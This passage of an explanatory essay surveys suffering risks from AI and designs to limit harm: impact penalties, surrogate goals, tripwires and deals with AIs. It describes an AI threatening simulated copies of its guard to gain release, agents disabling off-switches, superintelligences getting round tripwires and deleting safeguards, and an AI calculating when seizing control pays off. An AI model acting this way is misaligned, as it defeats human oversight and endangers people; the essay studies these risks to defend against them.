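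The torment happens in one case out of ten, even though neither side wanted it. If the rival never gave in to threats, the AI would expect to lose 20 by making one, so it would have no reason to. Nobody knows how often such threats would succeed among superintelligences.

*Superintelligence 12* mentions a stranger use of simulated people, which is to make someone outside the simulation unsure whether he is simulated. If an AI ran 999 simulations of its guard, each with his memories and his view of the control room, the guard might think it 99.9% likely that he was one of them. The AI could then threaten to punish any simulated guard who refused to release it. To make the threat credible, it might have to create simulated guards who could really suffer.

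Spite is different because a spiteful AI wants the harm for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide suggests that training could produce such a desire, much as evolution produced cruelty and vengefulness in people. For example, in a contest that rewards only the winner, an AI improves its chances by giving up one point to take two from its rival. An AI that won many contests this way might come to value its rivals' losses in themselves. AIs might also pick up vengeful habits from human writing, and the guide cites the hostile replies of Bing's chatbot in 2023. The fine-tuning experiments on emergent misalignment make this more plausible.

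An AI with spite as a final goal is not indifferent. But the same contest could produce one AI that hurts rivals only to win and another that has come to value hurting them for its own sake, and the two might behave identically until the contest ended.

### What the numbers are worth

Tomasik has tried to compare how much suffering different AIs might cause. His figures, which he calls "made-up estimates", are expected amounts of suffering in arbitrary units, not probabilities. A negative number means suffering prevented. "Human-inspired AI" here means an AI that broadly follows human values.

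| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker processes and other subroutines | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Extreme or bizarre projects | 10 | not listed |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake, such as violent games | not listed | 100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | not listed | 15 |
| Preserved or simulated wild nature | not listed | 3.2 |
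| Unknown ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | 100 | 70 |
| Unknown ways to reduce suffering | not listed | −50 |
| Total | 210 | 228.2 |

The totals are nearly equal, and Tomasik says the analysis has "huge error bars". Almost half of the rogue AI's total comes from the chance that it could expand the universe, which may be impossible. Without that row, the totals are 110 units for the rogue AI and 158.2 for the human-inspired one. The table is more useful as a list of things to consider than for its totals. It shows, for instance, why Tomasik doesn't assume that a future under human control would contain less suffering. People have more empathy than a paperclip maximiser, but they also want more minds to exist, and some enjoy cruelty.

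Experts on digital minds haven't given a better figure. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey in which several patterns in the answers suggested some risk of a near-term catastrophe for digital minds, but it leaves the probability to future research. It adds that digital minds could fare well overall and still suffer catastrophes, just as a mostly happy population can include people in torment.

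Theorists who take s-risks seriously disagree about how likely they are. Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that s-risks were comparable to extinction in severity and probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later guide says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, and gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. The second reason counts mainly against deliberate cruelty and does little to rule out suffering as a by-product, which depends on whether feeling minds are useful to an optimiser and how hard it would be to do without them. The guide says it is unclear how feasible it would be to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all. If this were very easy, suffering among digital workers would be unlikely by default.

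## Designs that aim to limit harm without stating all human values

If avoiding harm is easier than specifying human values, developers should be able to build an AI that does its job and leaves the rest of the world alone without first specifying those values. The main attempt to do this is the impact penalty, which lowers an AI's score for changing its surroundings. An AI carrying a box across a room would lose points for breaking a vase, even if its designers had never thought about vases.

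### A penalty for change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the AI's reward as

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the AI acts, and *s′* is the baseline state it is compared with. The function *d* measures how far *s* departs from *s′*, and β sets how heavily that counts. With a suitable β, the AI will walk round a vase instead of breaking it, because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the little time saved. The AI will still break the eggs it needs for an omelette if the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

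One simple choice of *d* is whether the AI can still get back to the baseline. This gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which measures how many options the AI has lost:

d(s; s′) = (1 / N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

*N* is the number of possible states, *x* ranges over all of them, and R(s; x) is how easily the AI can get from *s* to *x*. R(s; x) is 1 if the AI is already at *x*, 0 if it can never get there, and usually between 0 and 1 if getting there takes many steps.

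The researchers tested this in grid worlds, which are small simulations laid out like a board game. In one, a box blocks the AI's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so the AI can move it again. Suppose that, out of 100 possible arrangements, the AI can still reach 80 after the sideways push but only 10 after the corner push. If *R* is either 1 or 0, *d* is 0.2 for the sideways push and 0.9 for the corner push. Suppose also that the goal earns 50 points, each move loses 1 point, and the sideways route takes 7 moves while the corner route takes 5. Without a penalty, the corner route scores 45 and the sideways route 43, so the AI takes the corner route. With a β of 10, the scores become 36 and 41, so it takes the sideways route. In the actual experiment, the AI took the safe route with relative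 reachability but not with the simpler measure.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, measures how much an action changes the AI's ability to pursue other goals. The designers supply a set of these "auxiliary" goals, and the reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

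Here *a* is an action, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ is the total reward the AI could expect if it pursued auxiliary goal *i* as well as possible from then on. For example, three auxiliary goals might have values of 10, 6 and 4 if the AI does nothing, and 10, 2 and 5 if it acts. The sizes of the changes add up to 5, a quarter of the total of 20 for doing nothing, so with a λ of 0.67 the penalty is about 0.17.

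The auxiliary goals don't have to be sensible. Turner and colleagues normally generated 30 at random, and found that as few as five could be enough. Wedging a crate into a corner interferes with so many goals that almost any sample will include some of them. An AI can therefore avoid ruining what people want without a description of it, at least in a very small world. This is good evidence that limiting harm can take less information than specifying human values.

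The table shows how three AIs did in the five grid worlds.

| Test | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal without wedging a crate into a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Reach a goal without bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Leave the off-switch working | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Rescue a vase without putting it back in danger | Pass | Fail | Pass |
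| Leave a pallet alone on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The comparison is a little unfair to relative reachability, because the version tested used a different baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses.

The off-switch result is the most relevant to an indifferent optimiser. An AI that is off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases its ability to pursue almost all of them. A penalty only for lost ability doesn't count that increase, but attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. If Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, seizing power will also change an AI's ability to achieve nearly any set of auxiliary goals, so the penalty will discourage seizing power too. However, the penalty stopped an AI from disabling the switch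 only when the AI had an accurate model of its world and looked several steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error disabled the switch.

### The choice of baseline

An AI that is penalised when the world differs from its starting state has a reason to stop people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The AI takes the dish off the belt because eating it would be irreversible.

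The penalty can instead be based on a comparison with what would have happened if the AI had never acted. This solves that problem but creates another, called offsetting. In another grid world, the AI earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the AI, the vase would have broken, so the AI is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. The AI collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. By the same logic, an AI that had cured a dying patient could reduce its penalty by letting the patient die.

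Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The AI is then penalised only once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. But in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that people sometimes want an AI to undo what it has done. For example, if an AI opens the front door to go shopping, the wind may knock over a vase indoors. Under this baseline, the AI is penalised for the risk to the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. A good baseline would let the AI close the door but not put a vase it had rescued from a conveyor belt back on the belt. To tell these cases apart, the AI has to know what the task was for.

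Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an AI driving a car on a winding road stops steering, the car will crash. If side effects are measured against a baseline of inaction, the AI therefore incurs no penalty for spilling a passenger's coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that researchers on side effects use the baseline to measure an AI's impact, not to judge how well it performs. When the baseline is terrible, an AI can have very little measured impact and still produce a terrible outcome.

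### Which changes matter

Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't help, because a high weight shuts down the plant and a low one allows the poison. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free. Designers still have to say which changes are good, bad or neutral.

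This problem is worse for a more capable AI. Small movements can eventually alter the weather, so an AI that predicted every consequence of its actions would find that everything it did changed the world enormously. It would either do nothing or, if the designers lowered the weight enough, treat causing a hurricane much like causing a change of breeze. The designers could start with a high weight and reduce it until the AI does something useful. But the safe range may be so narrow that a single reduction skips past it, and the AI goes from doing nothing to doing harm.

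These faults weaken the claim that avoiding harm is easier than specifying value, but they don't refute it. Distinguishing poison from oxygen takes some knowledge of what people care about, though much less than a full account of V. Harm is harder to rule out for a powerful optimiser than for a plant with a few dozen waste products, because the optimiser could change the world in countless ways, as the burning building example suggests.

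Impact penalties based on an AI's own options can also miss harm to people. A household robot that can't mend a vase loses options by breaking one, but a superintelligence that could rebuild the vase atom by atom would lose almost none. The same might be true of killing people if it kept enough data to recreate them. These penalties would also do little to protect minds inside the AI's own computers. It could simulate a million people in agony and delete them, leaving its options and the outside world almost unchanged. Impact penalties are therefore better suited to preventing an AI from taking the Earth's sunlight than from running cruel simulations.

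### Penalties for language models

Recent researchers have adapted these ideas to language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limitations of attainable utility preservation: designers have to calculate the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal, they have no principled way to set λ, and they get no guarantee about how often the AI will do harm. Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker AI models. The penalty for an action *a* is

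Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer *i* and *a₀* is a cautious default action. The AI takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where U(a) is its own rating of the action. The system raises λ after a harmful action and lowers it slightly after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that, in the long run, the average rate of harm won't exceed a target that the developers choose.

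The method was tested on text adventures in which the player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible moves, and five copies of a smaller model checked for harm, dishonesty and other faults. These are the results for one game.

| Method | Avoidable ethical violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
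| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest move | 0% | 35.0 |

The method also let weaker models restrain a stronger one in a programming test.

The overseers could recognise dishonesty because they had learned about it from human writing. So this approach still needs information about human values, which it gets from existing models. It also assumes that the default action is safe, and Overman and Bayati say the approach is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The system becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first mistake kills everyone.

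*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five goals for an AI in place of a full account of human morality: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The task has the lowest priority, and the goals are weighted so that success at it can't make up for failure at any of the others. Nayebi proves, for a simplified model, that the chance of breaking the safety rules stays small if the AI learns each goal with only small errors. An obedient AI can still do harm, so the proof that people benefit overall also assumes that they switch the AI off whenever its plan would leave them worse off.

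Penalties can also make an AI less useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents asked one another for favours, some of which could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. In the extreme case, an AI avoids all penalties by achieving nothing. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the "inaction trap" and reports that agents trained only on penalties, with no reward for the task, never succeeded at it.

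### Keeping a distance from the worst outcomes

A failed impact penalty might lead to everyone's death. To guard against outcomes worse than that, which he called "hyperexistential" risks, Yudkowsky also proposed that an AI's design should be very different from any design that would cause one, so that no single error could turn one design into the other. An AI with a perfect representation of V violates this principle, because reversing one sign gives −V. If the AI might also give in to blackmail, a blackmailer could use V to work out exactly what to threaten.

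Yudkowsky doesn't ask for the same distance from extinction. He thinks it is unattainable, because a simple fault would be enough to make any AI powerful enough to save the world destroy it instead. Similarly, a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is only a small error away from one that gets −34, and engineers just try to prevent that error. He thinks developers can stay well away from fates worse than death, because those are a much narrower target.

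One apparent solution is a decoy. Developers could give the AI the goal

U = V + W

where W makes some meaningless event the worst thing that could possibly happen. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular long number on it, which nobody would otherwise write. If a cosmic ray reversed the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with these papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. A blackmailer would also threaten to print papers instead of torturing anyone.

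Caspar Oesterheld had proposed a similar defence against threats in 2016, and Yudkowsky reached the idea independently, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann calls the decoy a surrogate goal in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. For example, an AI might care as much about someone burning money as about someone spending the same amount to hurt its owner. A blackmailer could then get the same result by threatening to burn the money. One obstacle, according to Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, is that the two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

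The decoy also fails if an error reverses only V. The AI would then maximise −V + W, so it would torment people while still avoiding the papers. The GPT-2 bug similarly reversed only part of the objective.

### Why the AI would delete the decoy

Yudkowsky's own objection is that the AI would remove W from its goal. Suppose there is a one in a million chance of a reversal, and U gives a universe of torment −1 million points and a universe of papers −10 million. If the AI keeps W, a reversal produces papers, so the expected loss is 10 points. If it deletes W, a reversal produces torment, so the expected loss is 1 point. Deleting W is therefore an improvement by the standard of U, even though it brings back the danger W was meant to prevent. The usual reason for an AI to keep its goal unaltered doesn't apply, because the papers would exist only if the goal mentioned them.

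Yudkowsky considers a patch for this, in which W could refer to something that people don't care about but that would occasionally happen anyway, such as a certain pattern of cracks in a rock. The AI would then have a reason to keep W, because if it deleted W, nobody would prevent the natural cases. He adds that W must have a low enough weight that the AI spends only a little effort on this and doesn't neglect V.

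The weight must satisfy another condition. Suppose the natural cases would lose the AI 1 point in total, and preventing them would take resources worth 0.1 points. The chance of a reversal and the score for torment are the same as before.

| Decoy | Score for a universe full of it | Expected loss if the AI keeps W | Expected loss if it deletes W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that nobody would otherwise write | −10 million | 10 | 1 |
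| Cracks that sometimes occur naturally | −10 million | 10.1 | 2 |
| Cracks that sometimes occur naturally | −1.5 million | 1.6 | 2 |

Only the last decoy works. A universe full of cracks has to score below −1 million, or a reversed AI would prefer torment, but above −1.9 million, or the AI would delete W. Developers would have to choose a score in that range without knowing how likely a reversal was or exactly how low torment scores under V.

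### An AI that can't tell death from worse

Yudkowsky preferred to leave the information out. An early AI built for limited tasks could avoid all large effects except the ones its operators had approved. It wouldn't need a description of hell to avoid creating one, because that would be a large effect, just as moving a mountain would be. If an error reversed its impact penalty, it would try to change the world as much as possible. That would probably kill everyone, but the AI would have no particular reason to choose torment. If people trained it on labelled examples, they could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad".

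Such an AI would make terrible choices in some emergencies. If one plan had a 2% chance of killing everyone and another had a 1.9% chance of leaving everyone in endless agony, it would choose the second. One reader of Yudkowsky's proposal added that the AI would refuse to help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they dread. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, for example, it would have to compare that with being in pain.

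Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the AI's job. A system that designs machine parts under supervision will hardly ever have to choose between death and something worse, so it loses little by lacking the distinction. An AI that governed the world might face such choices often and would need the distinction to make them. This is a good reason to limit the advice to early systems, as Yudkowsky did. Language models already contain the information, so their developers could at most try to keep the distinction out of the models' goals.

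### Fail-safe measures

Gloor wanted AI safety research to include measures that would reduce suffering if people lost control of an AI, much as a sprinkler limits the damage from a fire. One such measure is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main goal, which takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. The hard parts are choosing checks that people with different values can accept and making sure that the backup takes over only when it should. If the backup goal is to reduce suffering, Sotala and Gloor's warning about blackmail applies too.

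Gloor's other main suggestion is that researchers testing an AI they don't expect to become powerful should give it a "dummy goal", one that would do little harm if the AI suddenly became superintelligent. The goal would have to be easy to program and pose problems hard enough to show how capable the AI is. Researchers need something to test with anyway, so this would take little extra effort if a suitable goal existed, but Gloor doesn't name one. Even a goal as modest as guarding one object would be unsuitable, given his argument about paperclip protectors.

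Gloor also suggested comparing alignment methods by how bad their failures would be. A method that usually works might still be a poor choice if its failures would fill the universe with miserable creatures.

Baumann's agenda, *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, adds several safeguards:

- a rule against causing suffering, or a term in the AI's goal that penalises it
- a separate network that detects plans likely to cause vast suffering and shuts the AI down
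- a requirement to ask people before creating new beings that can feel
- tripwires, which tempt the AI with an apparent chance to gain something by simulating suffering minds or by extortion, and shut it down if it accepts
- test environments in which the AI has no need to model other minds

The hope is that at least one of several safeguards will work. If five safeguards each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. But a superintelligence that could get round one could probably get round others, so the failures wouldn't be independent. According to the agenda, an AI would by default want to remove anything that limited its success, and a superintelligence might recognise any tripwire people could design. Building a safeguard into the AI's goal would remove the incentive to disable it, but if the AI can always gain more by making more paperclips,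 enough paperclips will eventually outweigh any finite penalty for suffering.

According to the agenda, layers of unreliable safeguards probably couldn't align an AI with human values, but they may be more useful against s-risks. An AI that can't carry out its preferred plan will look for the nearest alternative. That alternative may be no better aligned with human values, but it might involve much less suffering.

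### Giving AIs what they want when it is cheap

A 2026 proposal would change what an AI could gain by causing harm. Training may leave an AI with unintended preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as a desire for high scores from a grader. If the AI can get those scores only by cheating or escaping control, its developers have created a conflict over something they could have given it. Under the proposal, developers would give the AI almost everything it wants that is easy to provide, as long as it isn't caught undermining them, and could add a small bonus for good work.

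The reasoning is like Carlsmith's argument for sharing power. Suppose an AI values the best possible score at 1 and being caught at 0, and its developers promise it an outcome it values at 0.99. An attempt to seize control is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times the chance that the developers will keep their promise. If the AI is sure they will, it needs a 99% chance of success. If it thinks there is only a 70% chance they will, a chance of about 69% is enough. The developers' record of keeping promises could therefore make an AI safer without any change to its values.

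To find out what would satisfy an AI, developers could offer it choices between a guaranteed reward and a gamble on a larger one. They would also have to check that the AI still worked hard once it was mostly satisfied. It might make less effort, but it might also cheat less because it would have less to gain.

This requires much less information than specifying V, since developers need to learn only what the AI wants, not everything people value. But it works only if the AI's unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy. If an AI mostly wants high scores but also has some desire for power, its main unmet preference after receiving the scores is power. The method would also stop working on a superintelligence that was almost certain it could take over. Gloor's argument about spare resources also implies that an easily satisfied AI that did take over might cause more suffering than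 one that always wanted more.
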